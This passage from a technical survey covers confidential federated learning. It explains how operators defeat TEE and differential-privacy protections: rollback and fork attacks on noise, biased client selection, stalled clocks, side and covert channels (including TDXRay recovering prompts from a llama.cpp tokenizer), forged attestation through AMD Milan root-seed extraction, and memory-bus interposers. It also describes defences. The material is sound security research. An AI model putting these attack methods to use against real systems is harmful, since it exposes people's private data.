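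Adding the same noise on every run prevents the operator from averaging it away, but Eichner and colleagues explain that this fails when the operator can change the inputs. Suppose Alice's number is 7, the other numbers total 120, and the fixed noise is −13. The program releases 114 with Alice and 107 without her. Subtracting one result from the other cancels the noise and gives exactly 7. Fresh noise would have blurred that difference, so fixed noise is worse here. A program could derive its noise from a secret seed and the exact list of inputs, but the operator could then get fresh noise at will by adding a fake client that contributes zero.

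#### Noise that depends on earlier rounds

Forks are especially harmful to algorithms that correlate their noise between rounds, such as Google's MF-DP-FTRL. Takagi and Hasegawa (2025) show in *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* that an operator can expose a client by repeating a round in which that client takes no part.

In a simplified version, the first round adds noise z₁ to a sum that includes Alice's update, and the second round adds z₂ − z₁/2. The operator forks the program after the first round and runs the second round 100 times, using only fake clients that contribute zero. If each copy draws a fresh z₂, the average result is close to −z₁/2. The operator can then estimate z₁ and subtract it from the first round's result.

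A program that never saves its state can't be attacked by restoring old files, but it has to start over after every crash. Takagi and Hasegawa point out that clients can't tell a real crash from a fake one. A malicious server can announce a crash and secretly finish the remaining rounds with fake clients, which again reveals information about the earlier noise. The privacy accounting therefore has to assume that every planned round took place, even if training appeared to stop early.

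### Keeping usage counts with the decryption keys

To stop a rollback, something outside the operator's control has to record which state is the latest. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) describes how several existing systems, including ROTE and Nimble, do this. They hash all the saved objects into one digest, combine it with the value of a counter that can only increase, and sign the result, so an old state carries an old counter value.

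It is hard to find a counter the operator can't tamper with. SGX used to have its own, but Takagi and Hasegawa note that it is now deprecated. A separate security chip in the same machine could provide one, but an attacker can redirect the TEE's messages to a chip in another machine that the attacker controls, and the TEE can't reliably detect this.

Google's solution is to store the usage records next to the keys that decrypt the uploads. As Cheu and colleagues describe it, releasing a result involves these steps:

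1. The key service holds both in one database, in the memory of its cluster of TEEs.
2. A program asks for keys to certain uploads. If the access policy allows it, the service provides the keys and the program's latest stored state.
3. The program can run and produce encrypted output without changing that state.
4. To release a result, the program must update the state. The service makes this update a condition of the release, so the operator can't get the result without also using up the budget.

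This also handles forks, in which two copies of a program start from the same state. Both copies can compute, but once one releases its result, the state has changed and the other copy's update should fail.

The cluster keeps its copies of the database consistent with Raft, a standard protocol for replicated services. One machine, the leader, sends every change to the others, and a change takes effect only once a majority has recorded it, so the service can survive the failure of a single machine without reading anything back from a disk. Eichner and colleagues say that Google hardened the protocol against rollbacks, forks and replays.

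An operator could restart the whole cluster to erase the usage records, but this would also erase the decryption keys and make the uploads unreadable. The same would happen if every machine failed by accident, so the design protects privacy at the risk of losing the data.

The records can be small. In an example from Cheu and colleagues, a single entry marks all data from before a certain date as having no remaining budget. When a key expires, the service can also delete that key's usage records.

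#### Recovering from a crash in round 206

Long training runs can crash, and a rule against all restarts would waste weeks of work. Google's system allows a program to resume, but only from points where it can't produce a second version of a result it has already released.

Daly and colleagues explain the rule with a program that trains for 1,000 rounds. It saves encrypted recovery information after every round and releases a model after every tenth. In the same step that releases the model from round 200, the key service records which recovery information belongs to that release.

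If the program fails during round 206, a new copy can resume from the end of any round from 200 to 205. The operator hasn't seen any results from after round 200, so repeating later rounds doesn't give it a second noisy model to compare. Resuming from the end of round 199 would repeat round 200 and release another model with different noise, so the new copy blocks this.

The rule also covers complete reruns. The root TEE checks the stored state and runs the program only if it is starting for the first time or resuming from the last registered recovery point. A 0.58 limit on ρ in the program therefore applies to the whole training job. If an access policy allows several jobs to use the same upload, an auditor has to add up their limits.

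### DIST-FL and the choice of participants

Google's ledger controls how often results are released, but the operator still influences which updates go in. Wu and colleagues classify Google's design as protected against repeated aggregation but vulnerable to biased client selection. Differential privacy would still limit what the model reveals about each person, but the model could work much worse for a group whose data the operator kept out.

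An operator can bias the selection of clients by blocking messages from some of them, which Wu and colleagues call input/output manipulation. If the TEE chooses clients at random, the operator can also roll the TEE back and let it choose again until it picks a group that suits the operator. The operator doesn't need to know in advance what data each client has, because it can leave out different groups, compare the resulting models and refine its choice.

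DIST-FL replaces the single aggregator with 2f + 1 servers, each with a TEE, and tolerates up to f dishonest ones. With five servers, for example, f is 2. A training round works as follows:

1. The leading server's TEE generates a random seed. The servers record it in a shared ledger based on Nimble and derive the same list of clients from it.
2. Clients train and send their encrypted updates. The leader tells the other servers which updates it has received, using one bit per client.
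3. The other servers forward any updates the leader is missing and confirm that they have done so. The leader needs confirmations from f + 1 servers before it can aggregate, so at least one honest server has had the chance to fill the gaps.
4. The leader's TEE combines the updates and adds the encrypted result to the ledger. All servers take the next model from there.

Wu and colleagues tested the system on 50 SGX machines in three cities, with up to 3,400 simulated clients and two image datasets. They compared the accuracy of the trained models under two attacks:

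| Attack | Dataset | Single TEE | DIST-FL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only 20 clients per round instead of 50 | CIFAR-10 | 72.0% | 86.6% |
| Only 20 clients per round instead of 50 | FEMNIST | 74.0% | 82.4% |
| Clients with one kind of image excluded | CIFAR-10 | 12.5% | 84.0% |
| Clients with one kind of image excluded | FEMNIST | 15.2% | 81.6% |

For the exclusion attack, the accuracy figures are for the excluded kind of image, such as trucks. The simulated attacker already knew which clients had those images, so a real attacker might do less damage. The accuracy tests covered only the selection attacks, so the evidence for repeated aggregation is the argument that the ledger accepts one result per round.

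The protection roughly doubled the training time. DIST-FL took about 2,350 seconds to reach 84% accuracy, compared with 1,210 seconds for a single TEE. A version that put every client's update in the ledger was far slower, reaching only 33% after 2,480 seconds.

DIST-FL suits a consortium in which each hospital runs one server. If one company runs all the servers, nobody can assume that f + 1 of them are honest. DIST-FL also assumes that client authentication keeps out Sybils. It doesn't add differential privacy, so each round's average can still reveal something about the people whose data went into it.

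### Clients as auditors

Takagi and Hasegawa, of the Japanese internet company LY Corporation, use the clients as the outside memory. Their system needs only one server with a TEE and stores the training history as a chain of signed records. Each record contains a hash of the previous one and names the clients who will audit the next round.

For each round, the server starts a new copy of the verified program and gives it the chain. The program produces an attestation report that includes a hash of the chain's latest record. The auditors check the report and sign it only if they haven't already signed for that hash. Once enough of them have signed, the program picks the next auditors at random, adds a record to the chain and combines the clients' updates. If the server supplies an old chain, the auditors named in it refuse to sign because they have already signed for that hash.

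Some auditors will be fake, and others will lose their connection. Takagi and Hasegawa calculated how many auditors a system with ten million clients needs in each of 10,000 rounds. They wanted a successful fork and a stall caused by auditors dropping out to each have a probability of at most 10⁻⁸ over the whole training. If 10% of clients are corrupt and 10% drop out, 129 auditors per round are enough.

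Suppose the program requires signatures from 86 of the 129 auditors. Two forks need 172 signatures in total, so at least 43 auditors would have to sign both. Honest auditors never do this, and a random group of 129 contains only about 13 corrupt auditors on average.

The work for each client is small. Over 10,000 rounds there are 1.29 million audits, or about one for every eight clients. In each audit, the phone downloads about 5 kilobytes and sends back 64 bytes. The part of the trusted program that manages the state has about 700 lines of code, excluding libraries, compared with 2,300 for Nimble.

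However, the design depends on keeping the share of fake clients low. It assumes that a trusted registry certifies the list of clients, and an operator who could register millions of fake phones would defeat the design. The required number of auditors also rises quickly when only half the clients are reachable, because the server can then offer a pool with a higher share of corrupt clients.

A crash can also stall training if it happens after the auditors have signed but before the program has added the new record. One proposed fix uses a secret key to let a new copy of the program recover the choice of the next auditors. If that key leaked, the server could see each choice in advance and force crashes until it got auditors it controlled. Another fix needs no secret, but it requires the auditors from two successive rounds to be available.

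### Deletion dates without a trusted clock

Google's key service has no trusted clock, so it uses the time from the operator's system to decide when to erase its decryption keys. It never lets its recorded time go backwards.

This stops the operator from setting the clock back, but not from slowing or stopping it. If a phone uploads data under a key that expires on day 30, and from day 10 onwards the operator keeps reporting that it is day 10, the key never expires. Eichner and colleagues acknowledge that stale timestamps can keep data accessible for longer than the client was promised.

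Cheu and colleagues argue that the operator has a reason to keep the clock accurate. Every new key carries the service's time, and phones won't upload if the key appears expired or not yet valid. A clock that runs too fast would also erase existing uploads early. But these incentives are much weaker once the operator has all the data it wants.

The usage limits don't depend on the clock, so a late deletion doesn't give the operator extra training runs. But it leaves the data exposed for longer to any flaw someone later finds in the program or hardware. Google also deletes the stored ciphertexts after a time limit, but outsiders can't verify that.

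An honest operator has to finish training before the keys expire. If the keys last 30 days and collecting the data takes six, training has 24 days to finish. The key service also does not give a program any input key that expires before the program's output key, so that intermediate files don't outlive the original uploads.

Asking an internet time server isn't enough to fix the clock, because the operator controls the network and can delay the reply. Roughtime, a newer protocol, has the server sign a random number from the request together with the time. This proves that the server produced its answer after the request. The requester can also ask several servers and, if one gives a false time, prove that it did. Eichner and colleagues were considering Roughtime in 2025, but few servers were available, and the key service handles so many requests that it couldn't ask for the time on each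 one.

A user might also want to delete an upload before it expires. The key service could record that the upload has no uses left, which doesn't require a clock. But it would have to check that the request came from the phone that uploaded the data, and the phone would need proof that the service that accepted its data had carried out the deletion. As of 2025, Google had left both problems for later.

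## Side channels: what the operator sees while verified code runs

A key service can limit how often a program runs, but it doesn't stop the operator from watching each run. The operator's software schedules the virtual machine, assigns its physical memory, and carries its network traffic. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory to keep the operator from reading the data directly, but the operator can still see much of what the program does with it.

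Suppose a program reads one part of its memory for patients with a certain diagnosis and another part for everyone else. An operator who sees which part the program reads can use this side channel to tell whether a patient has the diagnosis, even though every byte stays encrypted.

### What the host can observe

The host is the physical machine and the operator's software on it. It manages the virtual machine's memory in pages, usually of 4 kilobytes each, and can mark any page as missing. When the program next accesses that page, the processor pauses the virtual machine and reports a page fault to the host. The host records which page it was, restores it and lets the program continue. By repeating this, the host gets an ordered list of the pages the program used.

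The processor's cache gives finer detail. In an attack called Prime+Probe, the host fills part of the cache with its own data, lets the virtual machine run, and then measures how long the data takes to read back. A slow read means the virtual machine displaced the data by using memory that maps to the same part of the cache.

AMD's SEV-SNP encrypts memory so that the same 16-byte value at the same address always has the same ciphertext, which the host can read. The host can therefore see when a value changes and when it returns to an earlier one.

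Zhang, Cheu and colleagues (2026), in *SNPeek*, present an open-source toolkit that records several of these channels on AMD machines. The main channels are:

| Channel | What the host learns | Who has to deal with it |
|---|---|---|
| Page faults | which 4-kilobyte page the program uses next | the developer, on AMD, Intel and Arm |
| Cache | which 64-byte line the program touched | the developer, on AMD, Intel and Arm |
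| Encrypted memory | which 16-byte blocks changed | Intel and Arm block host reads; AMD plans to from its Zen 5 processors |
| Performance counters | how many instructions or branches ran | AMD plans to hide them from Zen 5; on Arm it depends on the platform |
| Memory use | when the program needs more memory | the developer |
| Messages | the length and time of each one | the developer |

Page faults and ciphertext changes contain no random noise because they follow directly from what the program does, but recording them is slow. One test program took 0.46 milliseconds normally and 0.56 seconds while SNPeek traced its page accesses, about 1,200 times as long. That delay might annoy users of a live service, but nobody is waiting for an aggregator that processes stored uploads.

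Reproducible builds also help the attacker. The operator can build an exact copy of the verified program, run it repeatedly on invented data, and learn which traces go with which inputs before the real data arrives.

### What AMD, Intel and Arm leave to developers

According to Zhang and colleagues, all three companies exclude page-table and cache leakage from the protections they promise for their confidential virtual machines. A valid attestation report is therefore not evidence that a program is free of such leaks. The developer has to write the program so that its memory accesses don't depend on secrets.

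Intel blocks some of the easier attacks. On TDX, the host can't edit the virtual machine's page tables directly, and it gets a fixed pattern instead of ciphertext when it tries to read protected memory. Intel also tries to prevent single-stepping, in which the host interrupts the program after every instruction. After earlier attacks, Intel strengthened this protection in version 1.5.06 of the TDX software, which stopped every method known at the time. *TDXploit* describes a flaw in the strengthened protection that lets the host single-step with more than 99.99% accuracy, higher than without the protection.

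### Why the noise has to stay secret

Attackers have used side channels to extract cryptographic keys. Developers of cryptographic software defend against this by writing constant-time code, in which neither the running time nor the memory accesses depend on the key. This defence is well understood, and it is practical because the code is fairly short and it is obvious which data is secret.

Eichner and colleagues point out that a differentially private program's guarantee depends on keeping the noise and the values before noise secret, as well as the keys. In the earlier example with Alice, the program released 114 after adding noise of −13. An operator who learns the −13 can subtract it to get the true total of 127, and anyone who knows that total and the other numbers can work out Alice's.

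Running time can leak information about the noise. One way to draw a random whole number is to flip a weighted coin until it comes up heads and count the flips. Large numbers then take longer to draw than small ones, so the operator can estimate the size of the noise by timing the draw.

Zhang and colleagues deal with this by applying the definition of differential privacy to everything the attacker observes, not just the released result. A program that releases the same average for two neighbouring datasets but takes a second on one and a minute on the other fails this test for any useful ε and δ. The usual privacy proof wouldn't reveal the problem, because it covers only the released average.

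### OLIVE: sparse updates reveal which parameters a client chose

Clients often save bandwidth by sending only the k parameters that changed most, each as a position and a value. This can cut the data sent by a factor of 10 to 1,000. *OLIVE* (Kato, Cao and Yoshikawa, 2022) showed that such sparse updates can leak when a TEE combines them.

Suppose a model has eight parameters and hospital A sends only two changes, 0.12 for parameter 3 and −0.05 for parameter 7. The aggregator adds these to the third and seventh running totals, so the host sees accesses to two places in memory. The values stay encrypted, but the host can tell which parameters hospital A chose. If A had sent all eight changes, the aggregator would have gone through the eight totals in order, as it would for any client that sent all eight, and the accesses would have revealed nothing.

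The positions are sensitive because the training data's labels affect which parameters change most. An operator with some labelled test images can calculate which positions each label tends to change, then look for the label whose positions best match those in a hospital's update. One measure of the match is the Jaccard similarity, the number of positions in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If the label "tumour" usually changes positions 3, 5 and 7, its similarity to hospital A's update is 2/3. If "healthy" changes positions 1, 2 and 7, its similarity is 1/4.

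In one experiment, each client had images with two of the 100 labels in the CIFAR-100 dataset and sent the top 1.25% of its parameters. The attack identified the labels with at least about 90% accuracy. When clients sent only 0.3%, it almost always succeeded, because the few remaining positions were those most closely tied to the labels. Clients with many labels were harder to attack.

The operator doesn't need much test data; ten images per digit were enough for the attack on handwritten digits. On another image dataset, the attack worked nearly as well when the operator could see only which 64-byte cache line the program accessed, rather than the exact parameter. Kato and colleagues assumed that the operator could observe these accesses because earlier attacks on Intel SGX had exposed such accesses.

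#### Adding updates in a fixed order

An algorithm is oblivious if its memory accesses look the same for all inputs of the same length. For each value it receives, the simplest oblivious aggregator goes through every running total, adding the value to the right one and writing the others back unchanged. A processor instruction that copies a value conditionally, without a visible branch, hides which total changed. With n clients, k values from each and d parameters in the model, this takes on the order of n·k·d steps.

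Kato and colleagues designed a faster method based on sorting. Suppose the model has four parameters, and clients send pairs of numbers in which the first number is the parameter's position. Client A sends (2, 0.5) and (4, 0.1), and client B sends (2, 0.3) and (3, −0.2).

1. The aggregator adds a zero for every position: (1, 0), (2, 0), (3, 0) and (4, 0).
2. It sorts all eight pairs by position, so that pairs with the same position are next to each other.
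3. It goes through the list once and adds up neighbours with the same position. The last pair of each group keeps the total, and the others become dummies with a very large position number.
4. It sorts again, which moves the dummies to the end, and keeps the first four pairs: (1, 0), (2, 0.8), (3, −0.2) and (4, 0.1).

The sort compares and swaps pairs in an order that depends only on the list's length, so the host sees the same accesses whatever the clients sent. The number of steps grows as (nk + d)·log²(nk + d), which avoids multiplying k by d.

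The aggregation took a few seconds for a model with about a million parameters and 100 clients per round, each sending 1% of the parameters. That was more than ten times as fast as using oblivious RAM (ORAM), a general method that hides access patterns by constantly moving data in memory. Sorting is inefficient when the list is too big for the cache. In a test with 10,000 clients and a small model, processing the clients in groups of about 100 reduced the time from 290 seconds to around 10.

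Kato and colleagues also considered an alternative in which the aggregator allows some leakage and adds random dummy values to limit it. A client can affect k positions, and each of the d positions needs enough dummies to hide that, so the amount of padding grows with k·d. In the million-parameter example, k·d is ten billion even before multiplying by a constant factor, while the sorting method processes a list of two million pairs.

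### An extra pass through a loop in Google's analytics code

Random dummies are much more practical when a client contributes only one value. Google uses such a program to find new words that many Gboard users type, without revealing anyone's rare words. The program counts each word, adds noise to every count and releases the words whose noisy count exceeds a threshold. This standard differentially private algorithm is called private heavy hitters, and Google ran it on AMD SEV-SNP.

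Zhang and colleagues, several of whom work at Google, examined the code with SNPeek, using website addresses in place of words. They ran the program on ten copies of one address, then on nine copies of it and one different address, and the traces were visibly different. The new address made the counting stage take a longer path, because the program had to create another table entry. It also added one pass through the loop that adds noise and applies the threshold, which runs once for each distinct address.

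The researchers measured the leak on a shorter version of the program, which made the source of the leak easier to find. The attacker knows that the target visited one of two sites and considers both equally likely. The attacker supplies 99 Sybils that all report the first site, then lets the target's upload in. The table then has one entry if the target visited the first site and two if it visited the second.

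Zhang and colleagues recorded 1,500 traces for each case and trained a simple classifier on the numbers of code and data pages that the program used. They express an attacker's success as a normalised advantage,

(p − 0.5)/0.5,

where p is the probability of a correct guess. A coin toss scores 0, and an attacker who is always right scores 1. The classifier scored 1.0. The noise in the released counts made no difference, because the classifier never looked at them.

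#### Random dummy entries

There are far too many possible addresses for the program to put them all in the table every time, so Zhang and colleagues instead add a random number of dummy entries before the noise-and-threshold loop. The target can change the number of passes by only one, so a modest amount of randomness hides that change. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁹, the program adds about 200 dummies on average, which is little extra work when there are 10,000 or more clients.

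They also proved that (ε, δ)-differential privacy for the leakage limits the attacker's unnormalised advantage, p − 0.5, to

(e^ε − 1)/4 + δ/2.

If only the number of passes leaks, the attacker can guess correctly at most about 52.6% of the time at ε = 0.1. In tests on the noise-and-threshold stage, the dummies brought the classifiers' success close to this limit.

They didn't protect the aggregation stage. There, a classifier that counted how often the program used each page beat the theoretical limit, because the limit assumes that the attacker can't see such details. A defence would have to randomise the whole pattern of page accesses, which Zhang and colleagues left for future work.

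#### Guessing one site out of 301

In a harder test, the target could have visited any of 1,000 popular websites. The attacker was interested in the 301 whose addresses did not end in .com, .org or .net, since these often reveal a person's language or country. Sybils filled the table to make the target's upload easier to follow.

The attacker could always tell whether the target's site was one of the 301. When it was, the attacker identified the site with a normalised advantage of 0.44, which means the side channel closed 44% of the gap between always guessing the most popular of the 301 sites and always being right.

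The attacker in this test knew exactly how popular each site was, which makes guessing easier, but the advantage measures only the improvement over guessing from popularity alone. A real operator must also get the target's upload to a machine it is tracing. An independent gateway that hides who sent each upload makes this harder, as long as the gateway doesn't cooperate with the operator.

### A function that signals to the host

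The attacks so far exploit code that leaks by accident. An operator who can supply part of the code can write that part to leak on purpose. Security researchers call a deliberate leak of this kind a covert channel.

This weakens the earlier argument for private per-user functions, because these functions can send a message through their memory accesses before the program adds any noise. Daly and colleagues say that in Google's training system, the guarantee for private functions is "subject to known limitations such as side-channel observability".

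Zhang and colleagues built such a channel in a service from Google's Privacy Sandbox, a project that lets advertisers run their own functions on protected data. A language sandbox prevents these functions from writing logs or sending data out. Their malicious function had a 4-kilobyte page, which contains 256 blocks of 16 bytes, one for each possible value of a byte. The function could leak each secret byte by changing the corresponding block, because the host saw which block's ciphertext had changed.

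The channel carried 497 kilobits per second without errors, so sending a kilobyte of someone's data would take about 16 milliseconds. Hiding the ciphertext wouldn't be enough to stop it, because another version used 256 different pages and relied only on page faults.

If the operator both supplies a secret function and runs the host, a sandbox is therefore not enough. Someone the clients trust would also have to inspect the function, even if its source code never becomes public.

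### TDXRay: reading prompts on Intel TDX

Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (*TDXRay*, 2026) found four ways for a host to follow memory accesses on TDX despite Intel's extra protections.

One method uses a management function that Intel provides so that hosts can move virtual machines and their memory. The host can ask Intel's trusted software to block a page temporarily and is notified when the program tries to use it, which gives the host much the same information as editing the page table. Another method times the host's reads of a protected address. The reads return no data, but the host can tell from the timing whether the virtual machine recently read or wrote the 64-byte line containing that address. TDXRay combines such methods to trace unmodified virtual machines.

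The researchers used it to recover prompts to a language model. Before a model can process text, a tokenizer splits the text into short pieces and looks up a number for each one. The llama.cpp software keeps these numbers in a hash table, where each piece has a fixed place in memory, so the host can work out the text by following which entries the tokenizer reads. The tokenizer runs on the CPU even if the model runs on a GPU.

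The host first had to find where the entries were, which took about six hours but had to be done only once after the program started. After that, it needed to see each prompt only once. The researchers used another language model to clean up the recovered text and scored each result by

1 − (edit distance)/(length of the longer text),

where the edit distance is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. For 500 questions, the average was 91.5% with Llama 3.2 and 94.2% with Gemma 3. With each model, the host recovered more than half of the questions perfectly. In a second test with invented personal profiles, it recovered the US Social Security number in 90.8% of cases with Llama and 99.8% with Gemma.

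The delay was hard to notice, since tokenizing a question while TDXRay was running took an average of 62 milliseconds with Llama and 346 milliseconds with Gemma.

This matters for federated analytics too. According to Daly and colleagues, Google also runs a system in which language models summarise people's data inside TEEs before a differentially private step combines the summaries. If that system's tokenizer uses an ordinary hash table, an attacker could read the text before the program adds noise. Hornetz and colleagues didn't test Google's system. Their attack requires knowing the tokenizer's vocabulary, which is usually public.

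In response to *TDXRay* (2026), Intel said that developers can prevent this kind of attack in software by following its guidance on side channels. That is consistent with Intel's threat model, but it means that developers have to apply the guidance to every tokenizer, hash table and numerical library in the virtual machine.

### What Google has added since 2024

Eichner and colleagues excluded side channels from their threat model in 2024, leaving memory accesses, timing and message sizes for later work. In their March 2025 revision, they still said that the software had no application-level protection against these channels.

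The first specific defences appeared in March 2026. *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks* (Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on two side channels in Google's analytics platform. It presents an implemented defence against one and a proposed defence against the other, both of which use differential privacy to limit what the channel reveals.

#### Message length

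Google's platform divides large jobs among several TEEs. Each TEE counts its share of the uploads and sends an encrypted table of counts to a central TEE, which adds the noise. The host can't read the table but can see its length.

Suppose a query counts the users of each app on each type of phone. The operator fills one TEE with Sybils that all report Android apps, including Reddit, and then adds the target. An early version of Google's software produced a 190-byte message if the target also used Reddit on Android, and a 217-byte message if the target used Reddit on iOS, because the table then needed another row.

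The software now adds a random amount of padding. If one client can change the length by at most Δ bytes, the padding is

max(0, Δ + (Δ/ε)·ln(1/(2δ)) + η),

where η is Laplace noise with scale Δ/ε. The constant part makes negative values very rare, which matters because a program can't add fewer than zero bytes. If Δ were 27 bytes, with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁴, the average padding would be about 257 bytes. The real Δ depends on the query and on the maximum length of the text in each row.

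The amount of padding doesn't grow with the number of rows, so the relative overhead halves each time the number of groups doubles. However, the host sees the length as well as the released result, so the ε for the padding adds to the ε for the result. An auditor who looks only at the noise in the result would underestimate the total ε.

#### Memory use

Standard hash tables reserve more memory when they fill past certain fixed sizes. The operator can use Sybils to fill the table to just below one of those sizes. If the target's upload adds a new key, the table grows and causes a burst of page faults. Bell-Clark and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a table of about 712,700 different keys. An ordinary Linux monitoring tool can count the faults without interfering with the virtual machine.

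Their proposed table grows at a random point before it is full. After every new key, it compares a noisy count of its keys with a noisy threshold. It always grows if it reaches its real capacity. One upload can move the count in only one direction during a run, so the researchers could halve the noise scale for each comparison from 4/ε to 2/ε.

As of that paper, only the message padding was in Google's open-source library. The researchers listed message timing, the places where a program reads data and code, and changes in encrypted memory as open research. Their work also covers only queries that add up values in groups, and a training program does much more. Daly and colleagues still listed side channels as a limitation in September 2026.

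### Comparing the remedies

Constant-time code and ORAM can fail on hardware they weren't designed for, even though they seem to be the safest choices. Zhang and colleagues tested both in a program that retrieves items from a database of 1,000. The constant-time version read the entire table for every request. The other used an ORAM that the Signal messenger had developed for Intel SGX. The attacker tried to tell whether the last of ten requests was for a different item.

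An attacker who could see only page accesses had a normalised advantage of just 0.03 against either the full scan or the ORAM. When the attacker could also see changes in AMD's encrypted memory, the advantage rose to 0.80 for the full scan and 0.32 for the ORAM. Part of the ORAM's leak came from items with the value zero, because writing zero over zero leaves the ciphertext unchanged. The result doesn't show a flaw in Signal's own service, which runs on SGX, because SGX doesn't leak ciphertext in the same way.

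OLIVE's algorithms, which were also written for SGX, would probably have this problem on SEV-SNP. When the simple version writes a total back unchanged, the total's ciphertext stays the same, so the host could see which one total changed. In the sorting version, the host could see whether each comparison led to a swap.

The remedies differ in cost and in what they leave visible:

| Remedy | Cost | What the host may still see |
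|---|---|---|
| Read the whole table every time | grows with the size of the table | ciphertext changes on SEV-SNP |
| Oblivious table for a tokenizer | lookups about 53 to 369 times slower | number of lookups |
| OLIVE's sorting | a few seconds for a million parameters | number of clients and values; probably swaps on SEV-SNP |
| Random dummy entries | about 200 entries | page accesses during aggregation |
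| Random message padding | small for large tables | timing and memory accesses |
| Random table growth | not yet measured in practice | timing and individual accesses |

Oblivious memory slows tokenizers down, but Hornetz and colleagues found that a lookup in Llama 3.2's vocabulary still took only microseconds, far less than running the model. *OTRO* (2026) also examines oblivious memory as a defence for tokenizers. Using ORAM for all of a training program's memory would be much harder to justify. Bell-Clark and colleagues suggest starting with a small ORAM and moving to a larger one only when a noisy count shows that it is nearly full.

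Hardware changes would help every program at once. Hornetz and colleagues propose that Intel let customers disable the page-blocking function when they don't need it, and that the cache keep the host's reads separate from the virtual machine's data. Until then, a program could monitor its own page faults and cache misses and stop if they rise far above normal. This would catch only attacks that measurably slow the program or disturb its memory.

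The three hospitals can avoid many of these leaks more easily than they can hide them. If each hospital sends a full-length update, the aggregator can add the updates in the same order every time without a hash table. The developers would still have to check how the program draws its noise, and whether it takes a different path when it caps a large update or rejects a faulty one. Before the hospitals approve the release, the developers could run a tool like SNPeek on two inputs that differ in one hospital's data and compare the traces.

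## When the hardware that signs the measurement fails

Everything the hospitals check depends on a signature that only a genuine chip should be able to produce. An attacker who has the signing key can produce a valid attestation report for a program that isn't running, without needing to find a bug in the aggregator or watch its memory accesses.

### From the chip's secret to the signature

An AMD processor with SEV-SNP stores a 32-byte secret, the root seed, in fuses on the chip. At start-up, permanent code on the chip's security processor reads the seed, derives a value from it for the installed firmware, and blocks further reads until the next power cycle. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, reverse-engineered this process on EPYC Milan, AMD's first generation of chips with SEV-SNP.

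Each firmware component has a security version number between 0 and 255, which AMD raises when it fixes a serious flaw. If S is the root seed and H a hash function, then version v of a component receives, slightly simplified,

K_v = H^(255−v)(S),

which is S hashed 255 − v times. Version 4 gets the result of 251 hashes, and version 3 the result of 252. Anyone who has K₄ can hash it once more to get K₃, but nobody can reverse the hash to get from K₃ to K₄. A flaw in version 3 can therefore expose version 3's key without affecting clients who insist on version 4. AMD's older SEV chips signed every report with the same key and gave the firmware version only as a field in the report, so an attacker who extracted the key from old firmware could claim any version.

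The processor repeats this calculation for its bootloader, SEV firmware and microcode, then derives the signing key from the result. According to *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026), AMD knows either the signing key or the secret it is derived from, which lets AMD certify the key. A client therefore also relies on AMD to keep its own record of that key or secret safe. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the technology, lists AMD's key management among the things users must trust.

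### What a stolen signing key allows

In the earlier three-hospital example, the outsider had to run the consortium's image to get the measurement M. With a stolen signing key, the outsider can forge a report on a laptop, filling in M, a current firmware version, debugging disabled, hospital A's nonce and a public key of the outsider's choice. The signature is valid and every value matches the attestation policy, so hospital A encrypts its update to the outsider's key. The update has no differential privacy protection because the program that would have added the noise never ran.

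If the policy accepts any genuine chip, an attacker with the key from a single chip anywhere can forge a report that the policy accepts. A transparency log doesn't help, since the forged report names a program that is in the log.

Google's training system would be exposed in the same way. Even if its key service ran correctly on sound hardware, it could release the decryption keys to someone with a forged attestation report. That person could then read the uploads without using up any of the limited number of training runs.

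### The root seed of EPYC Milan

Shen and Qin recovered the root seed of Milan chips using software alone. The attacker needs full control of the host's software and the ability to replace the motherboard's firmware, which can usually be done through the server's remote-management controller. An untrusted operator has this access by definition.

The attack starts from a flaw in how Milan decrypts its firmware. AMD disclosed the flaw in 2021 without technical details. The flaw is in the chip's permanent code, so AMD can't remove it, and an operator can always reinstall the old firmware. AMD instead raised the version number of the fixed firmware. This worked at first because the flaw gave an attacker only the signing key for the lowest version.

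Once the researchers could run code on the security processor, they found that AMD had blocked software from reading the secret fuses but not from writing to them. They used this gap to recover the root seed in two independent ways.

With S, an attacker can calculate K_v for every version, including versions that AMD hasn't released. Suppose the hospitals require version 24. The attacker derives the chip's key for version 24 and signs the report with it. The signature then verifies against AMD's genuine certificate for that chip and version. Reading the patch level from the certificate, as WhatsApp's client now does, stops an attacker who has only compromised old firmware, but not one who has the root seed.

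AMD published a security brief on the firmware flaw in May 2026 that recommends protecting the firmware storage, which does little to help a client who distrusts the operator. AMD told the researchers in April that an internal expert saw no need to act on the fuse attack, because it depends on a flaw that was already public. AMD seems to have overlooked that it had contained this older flaw with version numbers, which the fuse attack defeats.

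The researchers tested one Milan model, the EPYC 7413. Newer Zen 4 and Zen 5 chips check the decrypted firmware against a signed hash, which blocks the attack's first step. An attacker would need another way to run code on the security processor. AMD's certificates identify the processor generation, so a consortium can refuse Milan machines.

### Attacks on the memory bus

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small device that sits between a memory module and its slot. All three exploit deterministic memory encryption, which Intel's server chips use, as do the AMD chips described earlier. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) explain in *Poster*, a summary of their TEE.fail attack, that Intel's older SGX chips for PCs had stronger encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes of memory, while the server design protects up to a terabyte.

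| Attack | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gets | Affected products |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | physical access; equipment under $1,000 | SGX attestation key | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory |
| Battering RAM | physical access; equipment under €50 | read and write access to SGX memory; corruption or replay of encrypted memory | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory |
| TEE.fail | physical access and control of the operating system; equipment under $1,000 | Intel's provisioning key; keys from programs inside AMD virtual machines | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory |

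Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap. Its interposer only monitors memory traffic, and SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that it can be built from second-hand electronics. A group led by KU Leuven, which had published a related attack in 2024, developed Battering RAM. Intel and AMD responded to the 2024 attack with software fixes, but Battering RAM bypasses them. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the device behaves normally while the machine starts and later redirects protected addresses to memory that the attacker controls.

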